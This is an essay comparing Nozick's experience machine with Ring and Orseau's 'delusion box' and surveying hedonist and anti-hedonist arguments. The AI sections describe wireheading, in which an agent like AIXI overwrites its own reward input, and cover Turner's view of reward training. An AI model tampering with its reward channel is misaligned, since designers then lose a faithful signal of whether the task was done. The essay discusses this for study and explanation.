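# Nozick's experience machine and the delusion box: valuing the world or only one's experiences

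## The two thought experiments

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives its user any experience they want while they float in a tank, believing it all real. He asked whether anyone should plug in. The delusion box is a later thought experiment from the theory of artificial intelligence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined a device that lets an artificial agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them, and asked which kinds of agent would use it.

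### Nozick's machine

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the user's brain through electrodes, so that the user feels as if they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The user chooses the experiences beforehand for, say, the next two years, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Anyone short of ideas can consult a library of experiences that businesses have compiled from the lives of many other people.

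Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), in a discussion of happiness. The sample experiences are grander there (bringing about world peace, loving someone who loves you back), and there are no compulsory breaks. A user can still programme a day or a year at a time, but Nozick insists that the question is whether to go in for the rest of your life. The 1974 text also asks about plugging in "for life", with pauses to reprogramme, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* overstates the contrast a little when it says that the 1974 offer lasts only two years and that this is the main difference between the versions. The pauses do affect how people answer, though. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the 1974 text to survey participants, 9% of those who refused said something like getting out every two years would be depressing. That is a fair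 worry about how pleasant such a life would be, but it doesn't bear on whether reality matters, so the 1989 wording makes the cleaner test.

Most of the other details in the two versions rule out reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with value. The reader is to assume that the machine works, whether or not anyone could really build it. In the 1989 version, its providers are "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", so the user need not worry about the operators' motives. The user forgets having plugged in, so knowing that a machine produced a pleasure can't spoil it. An optional random device supplies surprises for anyone who would find life dull without them. Other people may plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and Nozick tells the reader to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone did. He also dismisses the distress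 a person might feel just before plugging in, because it lasts only a few moments compared with a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick asks whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture, which almost anyone would leave. Philosophy students tend to ask immediately whether you can know that you are not already plugged in, and whether the machine's experiences would make up a real world of their own. Nozick regards both questions as legitimate but sets them aside as separate from the question of value, and the reader has to take the everyday notion of reality for granted.

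Nozick assumes, without saying so, that the person in the tank is the same person who chose to enter. Otherwise, the choice could not be good or bad for that person. Some philosophers have doubted that a mind could survive so much tampering with its memory, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thought experiment implicitly guarantees survival, and doubting this amounts to rejecting the terms of the case.

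Nozick doesn't object to using the machine briefly, since it might teach you something or give pleasures that are quite acceptable in limited doses. But he objects to readers who decide by theory, reasoning that the machine must be fine because only experiences can count. He asks anyone who would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse.

### Well-being, hedonism and mental states

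The value at issue is well-being, which philosophers use to mean what is ultimately good *for* a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but that does not settle whether giving it was good for the giver. The word "ultimately" excludes money, which is good for people because of what it gets them.

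Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, states it as the claim that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us other than as a means to something else. This view is distinct from two others that are also called hedonistic. Psychological hedonism is the view that people always do what they think will bring them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure overall, counting everybody's. Someone can accept hedonism about well-being without accepting either of these.

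Nozick counts as a pleasure any feeling that a person wants at least partly for how it feels. He accepts the awkward result that pain is a pleasure to a masochist who wants it for how it feels. This definition is broad enough that the pleasures the machine can supply include quiet absorption in a book as well as ecstasy.

Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, on which well-being depends only on how life feels from the inside. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize can improve a life only through its effects on the winner's mind, such as the pleasure it brings. Another mental state theory measures well-being by whether people *believe* they are getting what they want. It differs from the ordinary desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled. Suppose you want to write a great novel and, in the machine, are sure that you have.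 You have everything you wanted according to the belief theory, but your desire is unfulfilled according to the ordinary desire theory, because there is no novel. Objective list theories hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they are pleasant or wanted. Nozick's machine is a problem for mental state theories in general, because life in it seems perfect even though most of what seems to happen does not.

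### Agents, percepts and rewards

In AI theory, an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action and gets something back from its surroundings, called the environment. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a chess program as its example throughout. Its actions are moves, and its environment includes the board, the opponent, the referee and the program's own sensors.

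At each step, the agent receives a percept, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define as an observation and, possibly, a reward. In a board game, the observation might be the position of the pieces. The reward is a number, for instance 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that the designers use to mark how satisfied they are. Despite the everyday meaning of the word, nothing in this definition makes a reward pleasant. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which such numbers shape what an agent does.

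A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. An outcome can be a history, meaning the record of the agent's actions and percepts so far, or a state of the world as the agent's own model represents it. Ring and Orseau use histories, and for their reinforcement-learning agent the utility of a history is simply the latest reward in it. A chess program that values histories and runs on reward rates highly any history in which it receives the signal for a win. If it values states of the world instead, it rates highly any position in which its opponent is in checkmate. The two programs are hard to tell apart in normal play.

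Theorists usually study how a maximally intelligent, reward-driven agent would behave by using AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment, so it treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, initially giving exponentially more weight to simpler ones. After each new percept, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. To choose an action, AIXI calculates how much future reward each course of action would bring under every hypothesis, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best course. It explores unfamiliar options only when it expects that what it learns could bring more reward later.

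Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the calculation with a small example in which an agent has two actions. The first brings a reward of 1 every time. The second brings 2, but each time there is an even chance that everything stops before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, the third's by 1/8 and so on. Always taking the first action is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which comes to 1. Always taking the second is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which comes to only 2/3, because the chance of receiving the reward also halves at every step. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore picks the first action because its sum is larger, and it needs no fear of stopping to do so.

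No computer could run AIXI exactly, because the calculation ranges over all possible programs. No other agent gets more reward on average when environments are weighted as AIXI weights them at the start, though some agents do better in particular environments. AIXI is useful as a limiting case because designers who regret what a real program does can suppose that a more intelligent program would have avoided the mistake, but they can't explain AIXI's behavior that way.

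### The delusion box

In the delusion box thought experiment, a box sits between the chess program and the sensor that reports the game to it. At every step, the program makes a move and also tells the box what to do with the next reading. At first the box passes each reading on unchanged, but the program can tell it to report a win regardless, and nothing outside can interfere with that instruction. From then on, the program receives the top reward at every step, whatever happens on the board.

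Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent an ordinary fact about real machines, which have a good deal of control over what is near them, including their own sensors and the hardware that delivers their reward. The usual theory leaves this out by placing the agent outside its environment, where it cannot tamper with the channel that carries its inputs. AI researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement-learning agent modelled on AIXI would use the box. The name "delusion" can mislead, because such an agent does not have to be fooled, whereas Nozick's user has to forget about the tank. The agent can overwrite the reward, let the rest of the percept through, and go on reasoning about the world as well as before.

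Both thought experiments concern whether a creature or machine can care about how things are, or only about how they appear to it. Researchers writing about AI have compared the two, including Everitt and Hutter, and also Roff (2020) in *Expected Utilitarianism*.

### Maximising reward and learning from it

AIXI is a reward maximiser, which by definition chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward signal. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning is a reward-trained system, a term that describes how it was trained but not what it now pursues. People easily confuse the two, since textbooks introduce reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this is a mistake, which he made himself while writing a doctorate on the subject.

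Turner's argument starts from what a reward does during training. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the act, which was presumably about spotting the rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin. If the robot later works out that the button is the source of its rewards, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a habit of choosing things for the button's sake. If the robot had been acting on thoughts of reward all along, the presses would have strengthened those instead, and Turner accepts that a reward maximiser could come about this way.

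Training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, but it need not produce agents that want reward, because it favours just as strongly anything that reliably goes along with reward. If the goal in every training exercise happens to be the only red object in sight, an agent that chases red objects scores as well as one that chases reward. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

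This shows that training a system on reward does not imply that it wants reward, though a particular system still might. Turner later limited the essay's claims to one family of training methods. He also said he had not analysed language models that learn from large amounts of text before undergoing reinforcement learning, which is how developers now build many of the leading systems. Such a model may have been trained on a lot of text about rewards before it receives any.

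Turner offers a way, at least in principle, to distinguish a system that aims to complete its task from one that aims to maximise reward. The system chooses between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. A reward maximiser reliably chooses the reward. Scores from ordinary training cannot distinguish the two, because a chess program that aims to win and one that aims to get the signal for winning will earn the same scores until they have access to a delusion box.

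## The argument from refusing the machine

Nozick expected most readers to refuse the machine, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person. And they want contact with something deeper than a reality that humans have constructed.

Someone who wants to climb a mountain usually wants the feeling of standing at the top because they want to get there. Nozick thinks we want many experiences only because we first want to do the things themselves. The machine supplies the experience without the action that made it attractive. Nozick then asks why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but he doesn't answer, so at this stage he is reporting a desire without yet justifying it.

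Nozick says that we want to be a certain kind of person. He calls someone who has been in the tank for a long time an "indeterminate blob", and holds that there is no fact about whether this person is brave, kind or witty. Whether that is right depends on how the machine works. If it plays a finished recording, the user never decides anything, and in 1989 Nozick supposed that a person on the machine would make no choices. But Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a machine that only improves the options its user seems to have, and leaves the user to choose among them. Someone who spends forty years in that machine choosing to comfort apparent strangers seems to be a kind person, even though nobody received the kindness.

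The wish for a deeper reality is the hardest of the three to define. The machine can simulate contact with such a reality but can't provide it. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality. Kraut (2017) raises an objection in *Oysters and Experience Machines* based on the experience of reading a book. If the machine can give you that experience in full, with every word in order and complete understanding, it could teach you all of physics and history, and you would then know a great deal about a world that nobody made.

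### The transformation machine and the result machine

A reader might accept these reasons and still suspect that a better machine could address them. Nozick therefore imagines further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked.

The transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain yourself. Nozick uses it to test whether good experiences and a good character are enough. If they were, you could use it to become brave and witty, then plug into the experience machine and lose nothing. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this. He argues that the reason is not just that the experiences would have no connection with the person having them, because the experience machine could be limited to experiences that are possible for someone of your character. If the plan is still unattractive with that limit, something matters besides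 experience and character.

Perhaps what matters is making a difference to the world. The result machine produces any result that you would have produced, and adds your contribution to any joint effort. Suppose you would have spent ten years helping to build a hospital. The machine does your share of the work, patients really recover in the hospital, and you spend the ten years in the tank. With all three machines, you have the experiences, the character and the results, but you did none of it yourself. Nozick is most disturbed that the machines live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

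This procedure is only as reliable as the reader's verdict at each step. Nozick gives no verdict on the result machine and says he won't pursue the details. The right verdict on the hospital case is not obvious, because someone who cares mainly about the patients might be happy to let the machine do the work. Nozick's 1974 conclusion is cautious and partly about animals. He argues that until we know what matters to people besides experience, and know that it doesn't matter for animals too, we can't claim that only an animal's felt experiences limit what we may do to it.

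### From refusal to value

People's unwillingness to plug into the machine is a fact about their psychology, but hedonism is a claim about what is good for them, and people can care a great deal about something that does them no good. Bramble reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman takes Nozick to be making only the psychological point in the 1974 passage. In 1989, however, Nozick explicitly calls plugging in a question of value, so he needs a way to infer what is good for people from what they care about.

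The shortest version of the argument is a deduction: most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, and therefore hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the first inference, because what people do value does not settle what they ought to value. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who cares nothing for money is making a mistake.

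Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out a deduction that avoids this leap. If any mental state theory were true, most people who considered the machine would want to use it. Most people don't want to use it. So no mental state theory is true. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful, because people want things other than their own good. Hawkins herself, for example, would refuse because, once inside, she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and a promise that they would be fine would comfort her little. She tends to think that this knowledge is good for her, but she is also fairly sure that she would want it even if it weren't, so her refusal is no evidence against a mental state theory. To count only the refusals that people make for the sake of their own well-being, you would already need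 to know what well-being consists of.

The more promising argument is an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about connection to reality for its own sake. If this connection is good for them, that would explain why they care about it, and if nothing else explains their concern as well, we have reason to believe that it is good for them. This fits Nozick's own view that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

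Hedonists have offered two kinds of rival explanation, either of which could defeat this inference. One is that people refuse the machine for reasons such as fear of a breakdown or dislike of change, rather than concern for reality. The other is that people do care about reality, but that this can be explained without supposing that reality is good for them, for instance because caring about the truth helped our ancestors survive.

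How much a rival explanation undermines the argument depends on the standard of evidence. By the encyclopedia's standard, an observation is good evidence for a hypothesis when no other hypothesis is consistent with it. That is too strict, since a wet street would not be good evidence of rain if a burst pipe could also have wet it. Refusals are evidence that reality is valuable as long as they are more likely if it is than if it isn't. Rival explanations then weaken the evidence, perhaps a lot, but don't necessarily eliminate it. Lin (2015) similarly concludes in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that the thought experiment doesn't decisively rule out hedonism but does give us some reason to reject it.

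Bramble doubts that Nozick was arguing from people's choices. On his reading, Nozick asks what you would choose only to bring out an intuition that plugging in would not be best for a person. Hedonism implies that it would be best, so hedonism is false. This argument is valid and needs no premise about what people want, but it depends on the intuition, for which Nozick gives no further argument.

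A critic of hedonism can admit that plugging in would sometimes be a good choice, because the issue is only whether it would be best. Hawkins's students often object that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum who has little hope of anything better. Many philosophers who reject hedonism would agree.

### Which theories are in trouble

Older critics of hedonism often objected only that it leaves out some kinds of good experience. Hawkins mentions Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his mind. If that was a sensible choice for his own sake, clear thinking can be worth more than freedom from pain. But a mental state theorist can add clear thinking to the list of good experiences. This reply doesn't work against Nozick, because the machine can supply clear thinking too.

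Bramble describes one way for a hedonist to answer the argument. On Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, a pleasure adds more to a person's life if what they take pleasure in is true. Your delight at having written a great novel is therefore worth less in the machine, where you haven't written one. The theory supports Nozick's verdict, but only because well-being no longer depends solely on how life feels from the inside. Lin doubts that it is a form of hedonism.

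Desire theories seem to handle the machine better than hedonism does, since most people want real friends and real achievements, which the machine doesn't provide. But a minority of people would happily plug in. If someone wants only to feel a certain way, a desire theory implies that the machine is the best place for them. Bramble thinks most of us don't accept this. We tend to feel that such a person is making a mistake and would be missing something, even if they understand their own preferences. On his view, the machine is as much a problem for desire theories as for hedonism.

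People who want contact with reality face a further difficulty if they accept a desire theory. Suppose they could take a pill that replaced their present desires with a single strong desire to live in the machine. Before the pill, plugging in would frustrate them. Afterwards, it would give them everything they wanted, perhaps more reliably than ordinary life could. It is then hard to see why they shouldn't take the pill and plug in. The same problem arises without a simulation in the case of a "desire machine", which alters people's desires until they want the world to be exactly as it already is. They are never disappointed again, but they also lose any motive to change anything.

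Desire theorists can reply that only the desires you have now, or would have after careful reflection, determine what is good for you, in which case the pill doesn't help. They can also accept that the machine is good for the minority who want to enter it. Someone who understands exactly what the machine is, cares only about how life feels, and goes in gladly isn't obviously harmed. But a desire theorist who accepts this can no longer use Nozick's case to show that contact with reality is good for everyone.

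Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that asking people what they would choose already presupposes a desire theory, since only on such a theory would their preferences determine what is good for them. If so, a desire theorist can't use the result as support, and nobody else has any reason to accept the test. Her objection is fair against any argument that treats refusing as what makes the machine bad for a person. But Nozick explicitly denies that getting whatever you desire is the standard for what is good for you. Preferences can also be evidence of value without creating it, just as a doctor can learn something from a patient's appetite without believing that food is healthy because the patient wants it.

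### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers now compare two complete lives instead of asking whether people would choose the machine. The lives are identical from the inside, but only one is in contact with reality. The idea comes from Roger Crisp, and Hawkins retells it with twins. Molly lives happily in the real world to the age of 100. Scientists take her sister Polly away just after birth and connect her to an experience machine, where every moment of her life feels exactly like the corresponding moment of Molly's. Polly also dies content at 100, never having learned the truth. The question is whether Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.

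In slides for a talk, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument that Lin builds on such a case. Two people, A and B, have identical experiences throughout their lives, but B is in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him.

1. A's well-being is higher than B's.
2. If hedonism is true, A's well-being is not higher than B's.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The same comparison can be made without a machine. The encyclopedia describes a case from Shelly Kagan in which a businessman lives happily because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version of his life, everyone is deceiving him for personal gain, but he never finds out and feels just the same. In 1989 Nozick described a similar case, an artist whose admirers snigger behind his back, whose partner has secret affairs and whose children detest him. He said that few of us would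 wish such a life on our own children, however pleasant it felt.

Comparing two lives avoids several faults in the original test. Nobody has to decide whether to enter the machine, so a wish to watch over loved ones can't affect the answer. Polly's life is already over and her machine never broke down, which makes it easier to believe that the machine worked. She gave up no earlier life for it. Both lives are excellent from the inside, so nobody will favor the machine as an escape from life in a slum. Baber's charge no longer applies either, because the question is about well-being rather than preference. Hedonists can still suspect that other values affect the answer, for instance because Molly helped real people and Polly didn't.

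But the new version may be less persuasive than the old one. Bramble finds it much easier to believe that the twins' lives are equally good than that plugging in would be best for someone already halfway through life. A critic of hedonism therefore has to choose between the old version, which produces a strong intuition with many possible causes, and the new one, which rules out some of those causes but may produce a weaker intuition.

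Kraut accepts that indistinguishable experiences are the right ones to compare, but reaches a different answer. He holds that well-being consists entirely of good experiences, of which pleasure is only one kind. In his view, someone in the machine who seems to hear Bach's sonatas for solo violin is no worse off for the lack of a real violin. He thinks the same of a machine-made taste of chocolate cake. A child who chose to taste nothing but cake for years would, he thinks, have a poor life because her experience was so narrow, not because the cake was an illusion.

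These examples are convincing about cake and music, where the experience is most of what people want. They are less convincing about friendship, and Kraut admits that he leaves the case of false friends aside. His fallback is that even if some things other than experiences are good for people, no amount of them may be worth as much as enough good experience. If so, mental state theories would be false but nearly right.

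### When reality costs nothing

The comparison of identical lives has another weakness, known as the freebie problem. Molly has everything that Polly has, and reality as well. Anyone who is even slightly unsure of hedonism should therefore prefer Molly's life, since reality might be worth something and Molly gives up nothing to have it.

Suppose each twin's life contains 100 units of pleasure, and you are 95% sure that hedonism is true. You give the other 5% to the view that living in the real world is worth a further 20 units. The expected value of Molly's life is then 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 101, while that of Polly's is 100. You should pick Molly's life even though you are almost certain that the two are equally good. Someone who is 60% sure that reality matters would value Molly's life at 112, so a firm believer in hedonism and someone who thinks it is probably false would make the same choice.

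Things are different when choosing reality means giving up pleasure, as it does in Nozick's original offer. Suppose that life in the machine contains 150 units of pleasure and real life contains 100. If you think there is only a 5% chance that reality matters, refusing makes sense only if reality would then be worth more than 1,000 units, ten times all the pleasure in the real life, because 5% of 1,000 is the 50 units you give up. If you think the chance is 50%, reality need only be worth more than 100 units. People who refuse on these terms for the sake of their own well-being must either think there is a substantial chance that reality matters or think its value could be enormous. The encyclopedia concludes that a good test has to make people give up a significant amount of pleasure.

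The freebie problem is most serious for surveys that force people to pick one of the two lives, as Rowland's did. It is less damaging to Lin's argument, which starts from a judgement that A's life *is* better rather than from a choice. If you are 95% sure of hedonism, you should choose Molly's life to be safe while still believing that Polly's is probably just as good. People may struggle to separate that belief from their preference.

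Making Polly's life gradually more pleasant would help test why people prefer Molly's. If Molly's life contains 100 units of pleasure and you have a 5% credence that reality is worth another 20, you should prefer Polly's life once it contains more than 101 units. Someone who still thinks Molly's life is better when Polly's contains 130 units is not just choosing reality because it involves no loss of pleasure.

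### What "reality" leaves open

Even if Molly's life is better, it isn't clear what Polly lacks. The story leaves out whether Polly is alone and how mistaken she is.

The people Polly meets might be other users, simulated people with minds of their own, or mere appearances that vanish when she looks away. Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, seen by each person from their own position. He thought it might be less objectionable than the solitary machine, but still objectionable. Friends who meet there really talk to one another, and can help or betray one another. They can do things that matter to somebody else, and there are facts about how kind or brave they are. Nozick's complaint about a man-made world is the only one of his reasons for refusing that still fully applies. Someone who would refuse the solitary machine but enter the shared one evidently cares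 more about company than about being outside a simulation.

Living in a simulation also does not make all of a person's beliefs false. Suppose Polly spends years in the machine mapping a coastline. If the machine keeps the coastline stable, her map may be accurate, and she is mistaken only about what the coastline is made of. If the machine instead changes the coastline whenever she looks away, and stops her from noticing that her measurements contradict each other, her work is worthless even as a description of the simulation. The term "plugged in" describes both lives, and they could feel equally absorbing.

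Hawkins separates two further things that Polly might lack. What matters may be that the facts are as a person wants them to be, or that the person knows what they are. Suppose a woman wants her distant brother to be happy. On a desire theory, her life is better for her if he is happy, whether or not she ever finds out. A theory that values only knowledge implies that her life is better for her if she knows the truth, even if he is miserable. Polly's case doesn't show which theory is right, because she lacks both most of what she wants and the knowledge that she lacks it.

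## How hedonists explain the refusal

Many readers feel that Polly lacks something, and that they would lack it too if they plugged in. A hedonist can try to show that people would feel this way even if pleasure were the only thing good for them. Or a hedonist can agree that plugging in would be a mistake and argue that hedonism doesn't recommend it.

### Desires that pleasure has shaped

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) gives the most detailed explanation of the feeling. Silverstein writes about happiness rather than pleasure, but by happiness he means a class of mental states, so he is defending hedonism in the usual sense.

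Silverstein argues that something can do people no good even if nearly all of them want it for its own sake. In his example, tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave smoking as an end in itself. The smokers don't enjoy it, they neglect everything else, and they turn down a proven cure because all they want is another cigarette. Silverstein is answering critics of hedonism who admit that people want some things that do them no good, but who might still say that whatever nearly everyone wants for its own sake is good for them.

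The story shows that such desires can mislead, but we distrust this one because we know that a chemical produced it. Silverstein therefore needs an account of what produces the desire for reality. He builds one from the work of two philosophers, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, in roughly these steps:

1. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire grows stronger. When it brings unhappiness, the desire weakens.
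2. A desire strengthened in this way can outlive its origin. Someone who takes up philosophy because it is fun may come to want it for its own sake, and would carry on for some time after the fun had stopped.
3. People who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Experience therefore weakens the desire for happiness itself and strengthens desires for things like friendship.
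4. Being deceived nearly always ends in suffering, so people come to want contact with reality for its own sake.
5. In the machine, deception no longer leads to suffering, but people considering the offer still have the desire they acquired outside it.

Turner's robot, which learns to care about binning rubbish and not about the button, would acquire its goals in a similar way.

Silverstein concludes that people would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, and that their refusal is therefore no evidence against it. He adds that intuitions formed in a world where illusion hurts are poor guides to a case where it doesn't. Much more boldly, he argues that all our desires trace back to happiness, and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

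The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's explanation depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people are always after pleasure. Most people who consider the machine choose the less pleasant life, so they seem to be counterexamples. But the objection confuses what a desire is for with what caused it. A man who fears dogs because one bit him as a child fears dogs, not that bite. Silverstein says that people want things other than happiness, often more than they want happiness, and his account predicts that they will refuse the machine. He adds in a footnote that happiness need not be the only source of desires, as long as it is a major one. The objection therefore doesn't refute his claim about how desires form or his point that a hedonist should expect people to refuse.

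The bolder conclusion is harder to defend. If happiness is only one source of our desires, then our desires don't all point towards happiness, and there is no striking coincidence for hedonism to explain. Even if all our desires did come from happiness, pleasure might simply be a sign that something is good for us. *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008) attributes this view to the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Children learn to like ripe fruit because it is sweet, but sweetness isn't the only good thing about fruit. Friendship might likewise feel good because it is good for us. Railton thinks the hedonist's argument is strong, but he holds a desire theory.

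The encyclopedia keeps what it calls a weak version of Silverstein's view. People may refuse partly to avoid the distress of deciding to plug in, just as some avoid the dentist even though going would spare them pain later. This is a different explanation from Silverstein's, and he rejects it because he thinks anyone who dreads plugging in must already care about more than their experiences. The encyclopedia also accepts that calling the effect large would be speculation without evidence.

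### Hunters who cared about hunting

Roger Crisp, who suggested comparing identical lives, offers an evolutionary explanation. As Bramble reports, Crisp thinks that early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and so understood the world better, which helped them survive. He explains our respect for accomplishment similarly. A Stone Age hunter who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself would probably have hunted better, and his group would have rewarded him with status and a larger share of the available goods. We may have inherited his attitude whether or not accomplishment is good for anyone apart from the pleasure it brings.

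But evolution explains our attachment to pleasure at least as well. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated injury had more descendants than animals that didn't. If we should distrust judgements about value that arose because they were useful, it seems we should also distrust the hedonist's own judgement that pleasure is good. Bramble makes a similar point when he asks Crisp and Silverstein which intuitions about well-being they think we can still trust.

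One possible answer, from Hewitt's dissertation, is that goodness is part of how pleasure feels, so a person who is enjoying something needs no further evidence that the enjoyment is good. Nobody can check the value of contact with reality in this way, since its value is supposed not to depend on how anything feels. But hedonists also need to show that nothing else is good, and this doesn't follow even if we know from the inside that pleasure is good.

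Bramble also thinks that a step is missing from both accounts. Silverstein and Crisp explain why people want reality or accomplishment for themselves, but not why a reader with nothing at stake would judge that Polly is worse off. I can badly want to win a race without thinking that winning races is good for people in general. Bramble says he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, but still strongly feels that plugging in would not be best. His case proves little, because upbringing or evolution might have left him with the judgement but not the desire. Still, a hedonist who wants to explain the judgement away needs to say how it arises.

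### Worries that don't switch off

Nozick tells readers to assume that the machine works and that nobody outside needs them. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* (2010), Sharon Hewitt (now Sharon Hewitt Rawlette) doubts that readers' feelings will follow these assumptions. A visitor on a tower's glass floor, for example, may know that it will hold and still be frightened. Rawlette argues that removing a practical worry requires filling in the details that would make it groundless.

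Her earlier dissertation gives the longer argument, which starts from the fact that pain is useful as well as unpleasant. Paul Brand, who worked with leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet, designed gloves and socks with sensors that signalled when an action was damaging them. The patients carried on anyway. Brand then tried a system that caused pain where they still had feeling, and they turned it off. Pain protects people only if they can't easily get rid of it without stopping what is harming them. Someone in the experience machine has no such protection, and must trust the machine and its operators to deal with anything that threatens their future happiness.

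Nozick's suggestion that everyone can plug in makes this worse. Hewitt points out that machines would have to produce all the food and energy, treat the sick, repair one another, cope with a changing climate and handle any hostile people who stayed outside. An alarm to wake the users would help only if the machine detected the emergency in time, and the users would be out of practice at dealing with the world. In 2008 she found it hard to believe that people could build machines so much better than themselves at solving new problems. That is easier to believe now, but her point about feelings not following instructions doesn't depend on what machines can do.

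Hewitt then describes a world in which a hedonist would have no reason to stay outside the machine. All practical problems have been solved, nobody needs help, and the only things left to discover are trivial, such as the exact number of atoms. Compared with life there, she says, the machine "doesn't look so bad".

But this comparison removes not only the practical worries but also most of what people who value reality think is worth doing there, so they too should expect the machine to look better. In a fairer comparison, the machine has run for 300 years without a fault, while people outside go on making discoveries and helping one another. Someone who still refuses to enter probably isn't refusing out of fear of a breakdown. Hewitt could reply that the fear persists unconsciously, but that becomes less plausible the more reassurance people get without changing their minds.

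She also has an argument that doesn't need practical worries to explain the whole refusal. Hedonism itself can recommend treating things other than pleasure as valuable in themselves. If you keep calculating how much pleasure a new friendship will bring, you are unlikely to become close. A researcher who cares only about profitable inventions may give up years before a discovery that makes many of them possible. So a hedonist has good reason to encourage people to value friendship and knowledge for their own sake, even if they will then make the wrong choice about an imaginary machine. Hedonists can therefore consistently approve of the attitude behind the refusal, but this doesn't show that the attitude is mistaken, since a belief can be both useful and true.

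### Good for a person and good in other ways

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that readers confuse what is good for a person with what is morally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they raise this objection to the comparison of identical lives. Readers may prefer Molly's life, for example, because she contributed something to the real world.

The same confusion could affect the original choice. Survey participants sometimes refuse because of their responsibilities to others, despite Nozick's instructions to set these aside. The encyclopedia argues that people may be unable to ignore their moral judgements on request, just as jurors can't always disregard theirs when a court tells them to. It adds that even a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants the most pleasure for everyone, would usually have a moral reason to stay out, because she might then persuade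 two other people to enter, which would produce more pleasure than entering herself.

Silverstein thinks other standards are harder still to set aside. We may find life in a tank ugly, or feel it is unworthy of a human being because it leaves our abilities unused. On Karl Marx's view of human nature, for example, the most perfect life includes real work and real company. A life could fail by all these standards and still go very well for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin disagrees, and says he prefers reality "because it would make for a better life for me to live". Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that people can't easily tell which standard their intuitions come from.

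One way to test de Lazari-Radek and Singer's moral explanation is to compare lives that are morally equal. Suppose a mathematician spends thirty years on a proof that nobody will ever use. In one version of her life the proof is correct, and in the other it contains a mistake that no one ever notices. Her experiences are the same in both, she helps nobody in either, and nobody has deceived her. If the life with the correct proof seems better for her, their explanation is incomplete. But some people will see little difference, and others may be responding to the beauty of a correct proof rather than to what is good for the mathematician. Silverstein's version of the objection is therefore harder to answer than the purely moral one.

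The refusal also has a simple explanation that involves no confusion. People who believe hedonism is false will refuse the machine even if hedonism is true, an observation Stevenson (2018) credits to Barber and Fred Feldman in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*. That is correct, but it leaves open why they believe hedonism is false. Stevenson suggests that intuitive answers to the case are calculations about trade-offs, not judgements about what is valuable. This could explain why people disagree. But anyone who gives up pleasure to stay in the real world must be weighing something against that pleasure, and a critic of hedonism will ask what it is.

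### Can the machine deliver what it promises?

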